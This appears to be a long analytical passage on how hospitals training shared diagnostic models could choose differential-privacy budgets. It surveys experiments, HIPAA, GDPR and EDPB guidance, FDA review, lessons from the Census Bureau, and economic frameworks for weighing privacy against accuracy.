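The precision-recall curve shows precision, the share of alarms that are correct, at each level of recall. The F1 score combines precision and recall at one alarm threshold. About 2% of patients died. Per 10,000 admissions, the model without privacy protection would flag 88 of 198 deaths and raise about 310 false alarms, while the private model would flag 133 deaths and raise about 830 false alarms. Tertulino chose a separate alarm threshold for each model, so part of this difference comes from the threshold rather than directly from the noise.

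Tertulino suggests that the noise distorted the predicted probabilities more than the order in which the model ranked patients. But the area under the precision-recall curve depends only on that order, so this can't explain why it fell. More likely, the order changed near the top of the list, where changes have little effect on AUROC. If the model ranked 100 more survivors above a typical patient who died, AUROC would fall by only about 0.01, because there are 9,802 survivors. But a ward that set its alarm threshold low enough to catch that patient would have 100 more false alarms.

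The private model was run only once. In five runs without privacy, the area under the precision-recall curve had a standard deviation of 0.019, so a fall of 0.040 is suggestive but not conclusive. The F1 score fell more relative to its variation. The same effect could occur with scans whenever a disease is rare, so a hospital should check what share of alarms are correct, as well as the AUROC.

### Separate budgets for hospitals and patients

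To accommodate unequal hospitals, Liu, Hu and colleagues propose that each hospital set its own privacy budget, ε and δ, for its own records and add the noise this budget requires. Hospitals in different states or countries may have to meet different standards, so this spares them from having to agree on one budget. A stricter hospital sends noisier updates but can still use the shared model.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also tested a compromise between a shared model and separate ones, in which each site keeps its own model and training pulls it towards the average. A stronger pull cancels more noise but preserves less of what is particular to the site. The compromise usually matched or beat both extremes, except under very strict privacy. But the tests used no medical data, and every site had the same epsilon. They argue that different dataset sizes would have the same effect as different budgets.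 The strength of the pull must also be tuned, and every trial run on patient data uses some of the privacy budget. They left this use out of their main comparisons.

Budgets can also vary between patients. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy*, do this by adjusting how often each record is sampled in training. In the approximation above, sampling a patient half as often halves that patient's μ. But the patients who want the most privacy then contribute the least, so if they mostly belong to one group, the model may serve that group worse. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) tried personal budgets on 50,000 cancer records divided among ten countries. The records were synthetic, so the experiment can't show how real patients would choose or how their choices would affect the model.

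All these guarantees are weaker for someone treated at two hospitals. If one hospital uses an epsilon of 1 and the other an epsilon of 3, simply adding the two gives an epsilon of 4 for a patient with one record at each. Liu, Hu and colleagues assume that each person has a single record in the whole federation, which suits pupils who attend one school but not patients referred from a local hospital to a specialist centre.

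A patient's privacy losses at two hospitals, measured in μ, combine as √(μ₁² + μ₂²). For a patient of both hospitals in the earlier example, the total is still about 2.07, because nearly all of the loss comes from the small hospital. For a patient of two such small hospitals, the total is 2.93, which raises the limit on a membership attack from 0.93 to 0.98. The hospitals would not know they shared a patient unless they matched their patient lists, and the matching could itself reveal where people had received treatment.

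### Retraining on new patients

Hospitals replace scanners, see new diseases and add diagnoses, so they need to retrain their models. Each retraining on the same patients uses more of the privacy budget. If a yearly run uses a ρ of 0.021 (an epsilon of 1 with δ at one in 100,000), ten runs on the same records bring the total ρ to 0.21 and epsilon to 3.3. An attacker's belief could then rise from 1% to about 22%, compared with 2.7% after one run.

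A hospital can avoid using more of its earlier patients' privacy budget by training each new version of the model only on new patients. The new version can start from last year's model without using more of that budget, because last year's model is already differentially private. Patients who return for a scan every year would still accumulate privacy loss.

A model trained only on new patients gets worse at what it learned earlier. In *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) divided Stanford's chest X-rays among four simulated hospitals and trained a model in three stages, with new findings to recognise at each stage. Without privacy noise, training on all the data together gave an average AUROC of 0.868. Training only on each stage's new data gave 0.804, and performance on the earlier stages fell by 0.097 from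 its peak.

They reduced the forgetting by discouraging changes to parameters that had mattered in earlier stages and by keeping compact numerical summaries of old images, called prototypes, for later training. With both methods, AUROC was 0.862 without noise, 0.859 with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and 0.846 with a multiplier of 1.

The prototypes may undermine the privacy guarantee. A prototype can come from a single earlier patient's image, and it influences the gradient of every new image in later stages. Clipping limits the influence of each new image, but not the total influence that one earlier patient has through all the new images. The standard privacy accounting that Sinhal and colleagues used does not include this total influence. They report only that epsilon was "in the single-digit range" and do not give separate values for their largest hospital, which had 40% of the patients,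 and their smallest, which had 10%.

### How researchers chose their settings

The federated medical studies offer little guidance on choosing a budget. Tertulino used settings that the study describes as the privacy software's standard defaults. Wang and colleagues, Hoang, and Khan and colleagues each tried a series of round values for epsilon, while Sinhal and colleagues picked two noise multipliers and estimated epsilon afterwards. These are reasonable ways to explore a trade-off, but they do not establish how much risk patients should accept or how much accuracy doctors need.

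Many earlier studies don't report enough for a hospital to copy their settings. Mohammadi and colleagues list 29 medical studies that used DP-SGD. Five of the nine federated studies don't state how they added up privacy loss, compared with three of the 20 that trained on pooled data.

All five federated experiments described here also simulated hospitals by dividing existing datasets. No real hospital had to accept a privacy budget, explain it to patients or deal with the resulting errors, so the experiments can't show how a federation in clinical use would choose its settings. Sinhal and colleagues expect that developers of such a system would have to work with hospital compliance teams to choose acceptable budgets and monitor the cumulative privacy loss, but they don't propose a procedure.

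## Who may set the budget for hospital data

No law in the United States or the European Union assigns an official or committee to choose epsilon for a model trained across hospitals. The hospitals can agree on a value by contract, and several bodies can object to the result if patients are too easy to identify or the model diagnoses too poorly. But these bodies apply standards such as "very small" or "insignificant" risk, and none of them has to name a number. One committee (DSEP) chose the Census budget, and the Secretary of Commerce could overrule it. Authority over a hospital budget is instead divided among the hospitals and these bodies, most of which consider only privacy or only diagnostic accuracy.

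### An expert's judgement under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the confidentiality of medical records, restricts what hospitals may do with information that could identify a patient. These restrictions end once the hospital has de-identified the information. The de-identification rule, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, allows two methods, neither of which mentions differential privacy.

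Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs and all dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The method doesn't require noise, so a hospital that strips these identifiers from its chest X-rays could meet the standard and then train a model without differential privacy, which amounts to an infinite epsilon.

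It is uncertain whether a scan can ever pass this test. The list includes biometric identifiers and "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and researchers have matched different chest X-rays of the same person. However, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, advises that reading studies of re-identification does not by itself give a hospital "actual knowledge".

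The other method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical experience must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. According to HHS, no numerical level of risk always counts as very small, so the expert defines it case by case. HHS doesn't require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate. The expert must document the methods and results, and the department's Office for Civil Rights can ask to see them.

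Under this method, an expert could adopt differential privacy and choose an epsilon. HHS already lists perturbation as an acceptable technique and gives the example of replacing a patient's age with a random value close to the true one. The federal government therefore accepts this kind of noise in medical records, although the Commerce Department banned it from its own statistics in June 2026.

However, the expert could not defend an epsilon the way DSEP did, because HHS states that the usefulness of the data does not determine whether a hospital has met the standard. A hospital could not justify an epsilon of 20 by arguing that doctors need an accurate model. It would have to show that the risk at 20 is very small, presumably by testing attacks on the model, since the formal guarantee at that level rules out very little.

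How strict the expert is will depend on which attackers the expert considers. HHS treats the fact that a named person was treated at a certain clinic as protected information, and a successful membership attack on one hospital's model could reveal it. But the attacker needs the person's scan, and an expert may reasonably conclude that the people who will receive the model don't have it. Differential privacy makes no such assumption about what the attacker has. Two competent experts could therefore approve very different budgets for the same model, and hospitals that use different experts could end up with different definitions of "very small" risk.

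HHS expects experts to consider repeated releases. If a hospital produces two versions of a dataset, the expert must make sure nobody can combine them to identify patients. Some experts also put a time limit on their approval. These practices resemble adding up a privacy budget over yearly retraining, but they don't include a calculation of the total.

### Contracts between hospitals

The hospitals can set epsilon more directly than anyone else, by writing it into their agreements. If the company that coordinates training handles protected information on their behalf, HIPAA treats it as a business associate and requires a contract. According to HHS, a business associate may de-identify patient data only as far as that contract authorises. The hospitals could therefore authorise the company to train and release a model only at a stated epsilon and delta per patient.

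HIPAA also lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which lacks names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and postal codes. They may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement. The agreement must specify who may use the data and for what, forbid the recipient from identifying or contacting patients, and require "appropriate safeguards", which the parties choose.

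A breach is easier to prove if the agreement sets a numerical limit on epsilon. A hospital that learns of a pattern of serious breaches must try to end them. If it fails, it must stop sharing the data and report the recipient to the Secretary of HHS. If the agreement caps epsilon at 3 per patient and the privacy accountant's log shows 9, the hospital can prove a breach. If the agreement requires only appropriate safeguards, the hospital would have to argue about whether 9 was appropriate.

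A data use agreement does not replace the expert's analysis, but HHS allows the expert to consider one as a way of reducing risk. Hospitals that share fully de-identified data do not need an agreement. A small hospital that wants to join a large network may have to accept the budget the others have already chosen, even though common settings protect its patients least.

### Ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board (formally an institutional review board) must approve most federally funded research on people. Federal rules require the board to check that researchers have minimised the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that privacy and confidentiality are adequately protected. A board could refuse to approve a study if it judged that the proposed epsilon gave participants too little privacy. The rules do not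 set a value for epsilon or require differential privacy.

Institutional review boards seem well placed to weigh privacy against accuracy, because they already compare risks with benefits. One board usually reviews a federally funded study for all its US sites, so it could also prevent sites from setting different budgets. However, federal rules tell boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the research risks. If noise added in training causes a model to miss a future patient's tumour, that harm is arguably a long-range effect. The board can count an accurate model as a benefit of the research, but its main duty is to the people whose scans the researchers use.

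Many projects would not receive a full ethics review. Research on data that nobody can readily link to a person generally falls outside the rules, and much research on existing medical records is exempt if HIPAA already covers it. A board may then have to decide only whether researchers can use the records without asking each patient. HIPAA allows this if the risk to privacy is no more than minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. A company that develops a product with its own money may not need an ethics board's review to train the model.

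### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell diagnostic software as a medical device in the United States. It examines how well the software works, not how much the model reveals about the patients in its training data.

For software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease in images, FDA regulations require the manufacturer to report measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The test set must contain enough cases from each important group, such as patients with other diseases or images from different scanners, to estimate performance in that group. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends reporting results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The regulations do not mention differential privacy.

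The FDA can therefore set a lower limit on epsilon. If a very small budget makes a model too inaccurate, or accurate only for some patients, the model should fail FDA review. This check is limited because the FDA usually compares a new device with one already on the market, not with the same model trained with less noise. In the chest X-ray experiments by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the best model missed 31 more of every 1,000 positive cases at an epsilon of up to 1 than without privacy. If an existing product did worse than both versions, both could pass, and the FDA would have no reason to ask about the difference between them.

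Retraining raises a similar problem. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes and then update the software without a new application. The plan describes how the manufacturer will test each new version, but the FDA does not keep a running total of the privacy loss for patients whose scans the manufacturer uses each time it retrains the model.

### Who is responsible under European law

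The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the "controller", whoever decides why and how personal data is used, responsible for protecting it. Hospitals that decide together to train a model are normally joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who is responsible for what and to make the main points of their agreement available to patients. Patients can exercise their rights against any of the hospitals. Article 26 doesn't require the agreement to include a privacy budget.

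The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises the parties to settle these roles before they process any data for an AI model. Its draft guidelines on scientific research, published in April 2026, repeat that the parties must assess and document how they divide responsibility.

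If the coordinating company only follows the hospitals' instructions, it is a "processor". Under earlier EDPB guidance, controllers must decide the essential matters, such as whose data to use and for how long, but may leave details like the choice of software and specific security measures to the processor. Epsilon does not clearly fall into either category. There is a good case that the hospitals should decide it, because it determines how much a model may reveal about each patient and how many diagnoses the model gets wrong. However, it resembles a security setting, and a company could present it as one. A company that chose the budget to suit its own product could become a controller itself.

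### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so hospitals have a strong reason to claim that their trained model is anonymous. In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that authorities must decide this case by case, and that a model is not anonymous simply because it contains parameters instead of records. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract training patients' personal data from it, or obtain that data through queries, must be "insignificant" for every patient, given all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

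The opinion names differential privacy as one technique that authorities should look for, but gives no values for epsilon or delta. No single measure is conclusive, so a hospital cannot show that a model is anonymous just by citing a small budget. Authorities should also look at documentation and at tests of attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The EDPB cautions that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. The Census Bureau's defence of its budget of 19.61 has the same weakness. A model available to the public may need more testing than one that only a hospital's employees can use.

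The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) come much closer to the mathematics. The EDPB adopted this draft on 7 July 2026 and, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, took comments on it until 30 October. One of its tests asks whether someone can infer something about a particular person that depends on that person's data. To apply it, the hospital compares two results:

- A(D), which it produces from the full dataset D;
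- A(D′), which it produces in the same way after removing everything about that person.

If an inference about a person works equally well on the results with and without that person's record, it comes from general knowledge and not from the record. Differential privacy makes the same comparison, but it uses e^ε to limit how far the two results may diverge, and the EDPB's test has no equivalent. Only an epsilon of zero would make the results identical, and the model would then learn nothing from the data. The EDPB accepts that some likelihood of identification may remain, as long as it is insignificant in reality. A hospital could plausibly call the risk at an epsilon of 1 insignificant. At an epsilon of 8, an attacker could become almost certain of an inference about a patient, so the hospital would need other evidence that real attacks fail.

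The draft sets no epsilon, but it would limit how hospitals can report one. It defines a record as all the data known to relate to the same individual, including images, so a hospital would have to state its epsilon per patient, not per image.

The draft also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, though they need not all be equally protected. If the same test were applied to a shared model, the result would depend on the most exposed patients. When all hospitals use the same training settings, these are usually the patients of the smallest hospital, so its few images could prevent the whole model from counting as anonymous.

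Contracts count for less under the GDPR than under HIPAA. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban on re-identification only as a supplement to technical measures, not as the equivalent of a legal ban. A processor must also treat data as personal if it is personal for the controller. A company that coordinates training on the hospitals' behalf therefore can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that it could not itself recognise anyone in the updates.

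If an authority cannot confirm that the hospitals took effective measures, it may conclude that they failed to meet their obligations, and it can order changes or stop the processing. Hospitals have to consult the authority in advance only if their own assessment finds a high risk that they cannot reduce. In most cases the authority would judge a budget after the hospitals had used it.

### Health data access bodies

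Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, each member state must designate at least one public health data access body, which could set the privacy budget before training begins. These bodies will issue permits for research and other secondary uses of health data, including training medical algorithms. The permit holder works with the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data.

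The Regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. Most rules on secondary use, including those for electronic health records, apply from 26 March 2029. Those for some categories of data, such as genetic and clinical trial data, apply from 26 March 2031.

A permit holder would want to take outputs, such as a trained model, out of the secure environment. The access body would have to be satisfied that the model contained no personal data, and it could make a maximum epsilon a condition of the permit. Of the bodies considered here, it would be the most like DSEP, because it could set a budget before the release. The access body would also know which other projects had used the same patients' records, information it would need to limit those patients' total privacy loss.

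The Regulation sets no epsilon, so access bodies in different countries could choose different values. It also leaves hospitals free to share data under their own contracts, so a federation that trains on its members' scans could continue without a permit, under the GDPR alone.

### What the US standards agency asks of a claim

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published in March by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guide arranges the points to check in a pyramid because a guarantee depends on everything beneath it. Epsilon and the unit of protection are at the top. The algorithm's correctness, accuracy and bias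 come next, and security, data collection and whom the participants must trust are at the base.

If a company offers hospitals a model "with an epsilon of 3", a hospital would need to know what delta is, whether the 3 covers an image or a patient, whether it covers one round or the whole training run, and whether the company saw the updates before anyone added noise. According to NIST slides on the 2023 draft, noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify systemic bias, and differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server.

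NIST's guide offers advice on how to evaluate a privacy guarantee. Neither HIPAA's test nor the GDPR's depends on it, so a value of epsilon doesn't become lawful or unlawful because NIST considers it strong or weak. A hospital network could give the guide legal force by making it part of a contract.

Mohammadi and colleagues recommend similar disclosures in medical research. They want every study to state epsilon, delta and the accounting method, and to report accuracy at several values of epsilon, both overall and by patient group. A hospital with this information could at least compare the accuracy it would get at different levels of privacy.

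### Decisions without an owner

The table separates the decisions the law assigns to someone from those it leaves open. The last column is an inference from how federated training works, since there is no public record of a hospital network in clinical use choosing its budget.

| Decision | Who has legal responsibility | Who decides if the contract is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the scans | Each hospital, with an ethics board for some research | Each hospital |
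| Whether identification is unlikely enough | US: the hospital, relying on an expert if it uses that method; EU: the controllers, subject to the national authority | The same people, without a numerical standard |
| Whether the model is accurate enough to sell in the US | The FDA | The FDA |
| Whether epsilon covers an image or a patient | Nobody specifically; the EU draft favours the patient | The engineers, through their choice of software |
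| The values of epsilon and delta | Nobody specifically | The coordinating company |
| Whether small hospitals add more noise | Nobody specifically | The company, usually through a common setting |
| The total privacy loss over years of retraining | Nobody specifically | Probably nobody |

The hospitals could make every decision in the lower half of the table. In Europe they are also accountable for the consequences, even if someone else chose the settings. But no rule requires them to discuss epsilon, and a hospital's lawyers may not know to ask about it. If nobody raises it, the software's defaults become the policy, and the usual default is to protect single images.

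The two groups of patients affected by the privacy budget are also represented unequally. HIPAA, ethics boards and the GDPR all protect the people whose scans train the model. In the United States, the FDA is the only one of these bodies whose main task is to protect the people the model will diagnose, and it learns about the privacy budget only if the manufacturer chooses to mention it. No one has to compare the model with a version trained at a larger epsilon and decide whether the extra privacy was worth the extra missed diagnoses.

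## Which parts of the Census procedure carry over to hospitals

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how the Census Bureau set its privacy budget and how hospitals could set one for a shared diagnostic model. The judgements below are therefore inferences from the Census record and the medical experiments.

*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, but for governments that use algorithms rather than for hospitals. Partnership on AI's *Differentially Private Federated Statistics* mentions the Census dispute over minority groups when it introduces statistics computed across many separate devices. The nearest case in health is *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024), which describes a release with an epsilon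 of 9.98. The health ministry's research platform was the main party setting the requirements. That project involved one ministry and one dataset, so it did not have to settle the hardest question for hospitals, which is how several institutions can agree on a single epsilon.

### Who bears which cost

The Data Foundation lists "who bears the risk, and who benefits?" among the policy questions that officials should answer openly. In the Census, residents bear the risk because they supply the answers, and they benefit because their districts and public services depend on accurate counts. The burden is still unequal, because a hamlet of 20 people gets a much less accurate count than a city does under the same formal protection.

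With a diagnostic model, the people who need privacy and the people who need accuracy are mostly different.

| | If epsilon is too small | If epsilon is too large |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose scans train the model | No loss, unless the model later reads their own scans | Someone may learn where they had treatment, or rebuild a scan |
| Patients diagnosed later | More missed disease and more false alarms | No loss, unless their scans also trained the model |
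| Each hospital | A less useful model, perhaps much less useful at a small hospital | Complaints, legal claims and lost trust |
| The developer | A product that is harder to sell | Legal claims, if anyone detects an attack and traces it to the model |

The first two groups overlap when a patient returns for another scan, but not when the developer sells the model to a hospital that supplied no training data. That hospital's patients are exposed to errors caused by the noise, even though their own privacy was never at risk. A privacy loss is permanent because hospitals can't recall copies of the model that outsiders already hold, while missed diagnoses continue only as long as doctors use the model.

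The developer has the most direct control over epsilon but should not choose it alone. Buyers can measure accuracy but rarely notice a privacy leak, so the developer has a strong reason to favour accuracy. For *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy in 2016. Almost all the organisations had put usefulness ahead of privacy when they chose their settings. In *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods*, Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues (2019) modelled a private firm that publishes population statistics. They concluded that such firms tend to get at least one of privacy and accuracy wrong, but that it is unclear which.

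### The committee and its rule

A single accountable committee could work for hospitals, but they would have to set it up jointly by contract because no hospital has power over another hospital's patients. DSEP could set one budget because the Bureau held all the data and the Secretary of Commerce had delegated the power. A contract between hospitals could also give the budget some stability by requiring every hospital to agree to any change, whereas the Secretary undid DSEP's work with one order.

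Giving each hospital one vote would be fairer than weighting votes by the number of scans. In the brain tumour federation that Khan and colleagues simulated, the largest institution had 171 patients and the smallest had 4, so weighted votes would give the smallest almost no influence. Perhaps a hospital could also veto any decision that would reduce accuracy for its patients by more than the members had agreed to accept. The committee would also need members who represent the patients in the training data and others who represent the patients to be diagnosed. The developer could advise the committee without voting.

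A research funder could also impose a rule from outside. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* describes an example from 2008, when researchers showed that someone with a person's genome could tell from a genetic study's summary statistics whether that person was in the group with the disease. Within weeks, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required informed consent before a study could use a genome in public statistics and restricted access to statistics from studies without that consent.

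The NIH limited access instead of adding noise. Hospitals can likewise limit who uses a model, but the Bureau could not restrict redistricting tables, which the public must be able to use. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) argues that medical records need a small epsilon, but that the right value depends on how much the publisher trusts the users. A hospital network that lets only its own doctors use a model could therefore justify a somewhat larger epsilon than one that publishes the model.

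DSEP's rule does not carry over as written, because it set no upper limit on users' "legitimate needs". In medicine, every additional correct diagnosis is a legitimate need, so the same rule could justify raising epsilon until the noise had no measurable effect. That justification would not be acceptable under HIPAA's expert method.

JASON advised the Bureau to start its 2030 plans with concrete requirements for preventing disclosure, and then to seek the most useful data that satisfied them. Hospitals should work in that order too. They could first agree on the highest risk they would accept, then look for the lowest epsilon that meets their accuracy targets without exceeding that risk. If no epsilon does both, they can decide not to release the model. The Bureau did not have that choice, because the law requires it to give states the redistricting data.

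### Accuracy targets and public trials

Accuracy targets tied to particular uses are probably the most valuable part of the Census procedure for hospitals. Outsiders could understand the Bureau's five-point redistricting target and check whether the Bureau had met it. Hospitals could set a limit on how many more cases a model may miss because of the noise.

The target would need three changes. It should also cover false alarms, because a developer can reduce missed cases by lowering the model's alarm threshold. It should compare the model with the same model trained without noise, because a model can perform well and still have lost a lot of accuracy to the privacy protection. And it should apply to each hospital separately. The Bureau tested its target area by area but exempted areas with fewer than 500 people. A similar exemption for hospitals with few cases would leave out the patients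 who may lose the most.

Public trials on old data can also carry over with changes. The Bureau could use the 2010 census answers, but hospitals have no equivalent national dataset. They could train trial models on public collections such as Stanford's CheXpert, which would use none of their own patients' privacy budget. Each hospital could then run those models on its own past cases and report the extra errors to the committee. The committee would have to treat any exact error counts it published as another release from confidential records.

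Hospitals could reuse the method of an earlier privacy trial but not its epsilon, because the results may not apply elsewhere. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* describes a model that forecast COVID-19 cases in German counties. An epsilon of about 2 gave a good balance between privacy and accuracy in both November 2020 and March 2022, but the paper warns against using that value for other diseases, models or datasets.

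A trial may also fail to settle disagreements. JASON found that even after the demonstration releases, the Bureau had struggled to convince users that the result balanced privacy and usefulness appropriately. Hospitals would have a better chance of convincing users if they set their targets before seeing the results, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing targets that the preferred model already met.

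### Published settings and a fixed total

The Census Bureau's practice of publishing its code and settings carries over almost unchanged. Differential privacy still holds when the method is public, as long as the random numbers stay secret. A federation could publish epsilon, delta, the unit of protection, the noise multiplier, the clipping limit and the method of adding up privacy loss. These settings reveal little about the design of the network, which a developer may want to keep secret. The federation should publish a separate epsilon for each hospital, because the same settings protect a small hospital's patients less. The hospitals would also need access to the training logs to check that the developer used the published code.

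A fixed total privacy budget is harder to copy, and the Census is a poor example of one because the Bureau kept approving new budgets for further files based on the same responses. A federation of hospitals should set a total budget for each patient before the first training run and count every retraining against it.

Under the strict limit that Dwork and colleagues describe, a dataset's owner never queries it again once its budget is used up. Suppose hospitals set a total epsilon of 3 per patient, with delta at one in 100,000. Using the accounting in ρ, they could train on the same scans in eight yearly runs, each at an epsilon of 1. After that, they would have to train on newer patients. One person Dwork and colleagues interviewed said that non-technical colleagues found it hard to accept that an exhausted budget meant no more queries, so hospital managers would need to understand the limit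 before they agreed to it.

A federation can enforce a total privacy budget only for its own training. If another federation also trains a model on a patient's scans, neither federation knows the combined privacy loss. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) lists how to divide a budget among institutions and other users as a problem that still needs research.

### An invented example with two hospitals

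Setting a target for each hospital instead of one for the whole network can change epsilon a great deal. In an invented example, two hospitals share a model that detects one kind of cancer. Each year, the large hospital sees 200 patients with the cancer and the small one sees 20. Without noise, the model finds 90% of cases at both. The hospitals are considering three privacy budgets, each covering all of a patient's scans and the whole training run.

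| Epsilon | Extra missed cases at the large hospital | Extra missed cases at the small hospital | Loss in sensitivity, both hospitals pooled | Loss at the large hospital | Loss at the small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 200 | 3 of 20 | 2.3 points | 1 point | 15 points |
| 3 | 1 of 200 | 2 of 20 | 1.4 points | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| 8 | 1 of 200 | 1 of 20 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points | 5 points |

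Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model finds. At an epsilon of 1, the noise makes the model miss 5 more of the 220 cases, which lowers pooled sensitivity by 2.3 percentage points. Sensitivity falls much further at the small hospital, from 90% to 75%.

Suppose the hospitals agree to use the lowest epsilon that meets their target. If the target is a pooled loss of at most 3 points, they choose an epsilon of 1. If it is a loss of at most 5 points at each hospital, they have to choose 8, which gives a very weak formal privacy guarantee.

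The pooled target offers the small hospital very little protection. It allows six extra missed cases anywhere in the network, and if all six occurred at the small hospital, its sensitivity would fall by 30 points. A target for each hospital prevents that, but the higher epsilon it requires weakens the privacy guarantee for every training patient at both hospitals. Raising epsilon from 1 to 8 avoids three missed cases a year, two of them at the small hospital.

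Before raising epsilon, the hospitals should therefore look for other ways to meet the target, such as pretraining the network on similar scans. The small hospital could also lower its alarm threshold if its doctors can handle more false alarms.

The loss at the small hospital is hard to measure because each patient changes the result by 5 points. If the versions with and without noise disagreed on only three patients, and the noise made no real difference, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance that the noisy version missed all three. Measuring a 15-point loss to within about 5 points would take roughly 200 cases, which the small hospital would need ten years to collect. It could shorten the wait by combining its cases with those of similar small hospitals, but adding them to the large hospital's cases would hide the loss again.

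### Abowd and Schmutte: weigh privacy against accuracy

The hospitals could instead put a value on both privacy and accuracy and choose the epsilon with the best overall result. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, propose this for statistical agencies. They treat privacy and accuracy as public goods, which everyone shares once the agency has set them. The agency chooses epsilon to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare,

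Σᵢ (−kᵢ × ε + aᵢ + bᵢ × I)

where I is accuracy, kᵢ is how much person i dislikes privacy loss, bᵢ is how much that person values accuracy, and aᵢ is a constant. At the best epsilon,

dI/dε = k̄ / b̄

where k̄ and b̄ are the averages of kᵢ and bᵢ. At that point, the accuracy gained from a slightly larger epsilon is worth exactly as much to the public as the privacy it gives up.

Abowd and Schmutte illustrate the method with federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which the government divides among about 13,000 school districts using published counts. Noise in the counts sends some money to the wrong districts. They set k̄ at $1,400, roughly the average loss of identity theft victims who lost any money. With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, the best epsilon is 2.52, and the typical error is about $2,500 per district, or 70 cents per pupil. If accuracy gets more weight because misallocated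 money affects the whole population, the best epsilon rises to 4.74. At an epsilon of 0.1, closer to what privacy advocates usually recommend, the typical error would be about $63,000 per district.

The $1,400 is the weakest part of the calculation because it is the loss to people who have already suffered identity theft, not the expected loss to an average child. If one child in ten suffered such a loss, k̄ would be $140 and the best epsilon about 5.4. Abowd and Schmutte present the calculation as an illustration and say there is almost no evidence on what more accurate public statistics are worth.

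To apply the method to the two hospitals, suppose that the model is trained on scans from 10,000 patients and that each missed diagnosis costs society $100,000. The table adds the cost of privacy loss to the cost of one year's extra missed diagnoses.

| Privacy cost per patient for each unit of epsilon | Total cost at ε = 1 | Total cost at ε = 3 | Total cost at ε = 8 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
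| $1 | $510,000 | $330,000 | $280,000 | 8 |
| $5 | $550,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 | 3 |
| $20 | $700,000 | $900,000 | $1,800,000 | 1 |

Nobody knows whether patients would put the cost at $1, $5 or $20, so hospitals could use the method to justify any of the three budgets. Counting five years of missed diagnoses instead of one would also change the best choice in the $5 row from 3 to 8.

The sum also counts five missed diagnoses the same whether all five happen at the large hospital or three of them happen at the small one. The committee could count each missed case at the small hospital as three, which would also change the choice in the $5 row to 8. But that weight would be a judgement about fairness, which the committee itself would have to make and defend.

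The method makes two assumptions that suit published counts better than neural networks. The first is that a formula gives the accuracy at each epsilon. This is true of the noisy counts in the school example, but hospitals would have to train and test a model at each epsilon. The second is that the harm from privacy loss grows in proportion to epsilon. This is a fair approximation when epsilon is small, but as epsilon rises from 1 to 8, the worst-case increase in expected harm grows more than 1,700-fold, rather than the eightfold the method assumes.

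The Bureau was implementing the framework as it prepared for the 2020 Census, according to *Vital statistics*, an article from the Terry College of Business at the University of Georgia, where Schmutte works. The idea of an explicit trade-off clearly had some influence, since Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist. However, the Bureau explained its final epsilon by citing accuracy targets and users' requests, not estimates of what people would pay for privacy or accuracy.

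### Hsu and colleagues: limit each person's expected harm

In 2014, Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy*, proposed starting with the harm that a study could cause to each participant. Suppose a person faces an expected cost of E from some harmful event even without taking part. If the study satisfies ε-differential privacy, taking part can raise that cost to at most e^ε × E. A study that compensates N participants for the increase has to stay within its financial budget B:

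(e^ε − 1) × E × N ≤ B

The researchers must be able to afford to compensate participants, and the study must be accurate enough. A smaller epsilon lowers each person's compensation, but the study then needs more participants to offset the noise. If no combination of epsilon and the number of participants, N, meets both conditions, the researchers should not run the study in that form. When delta is above zero, each person's compensation rises by δ × W, where W is the cost of having one's data fully exposed.

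Most hospitals would train on scans that they already hold, so they would have no participants to recruit or pay. Hsu and colleagues offer a variant for existing data, which caps the added harm to any one person at B₀:

(e^ε − 1) × E ≤ B₀

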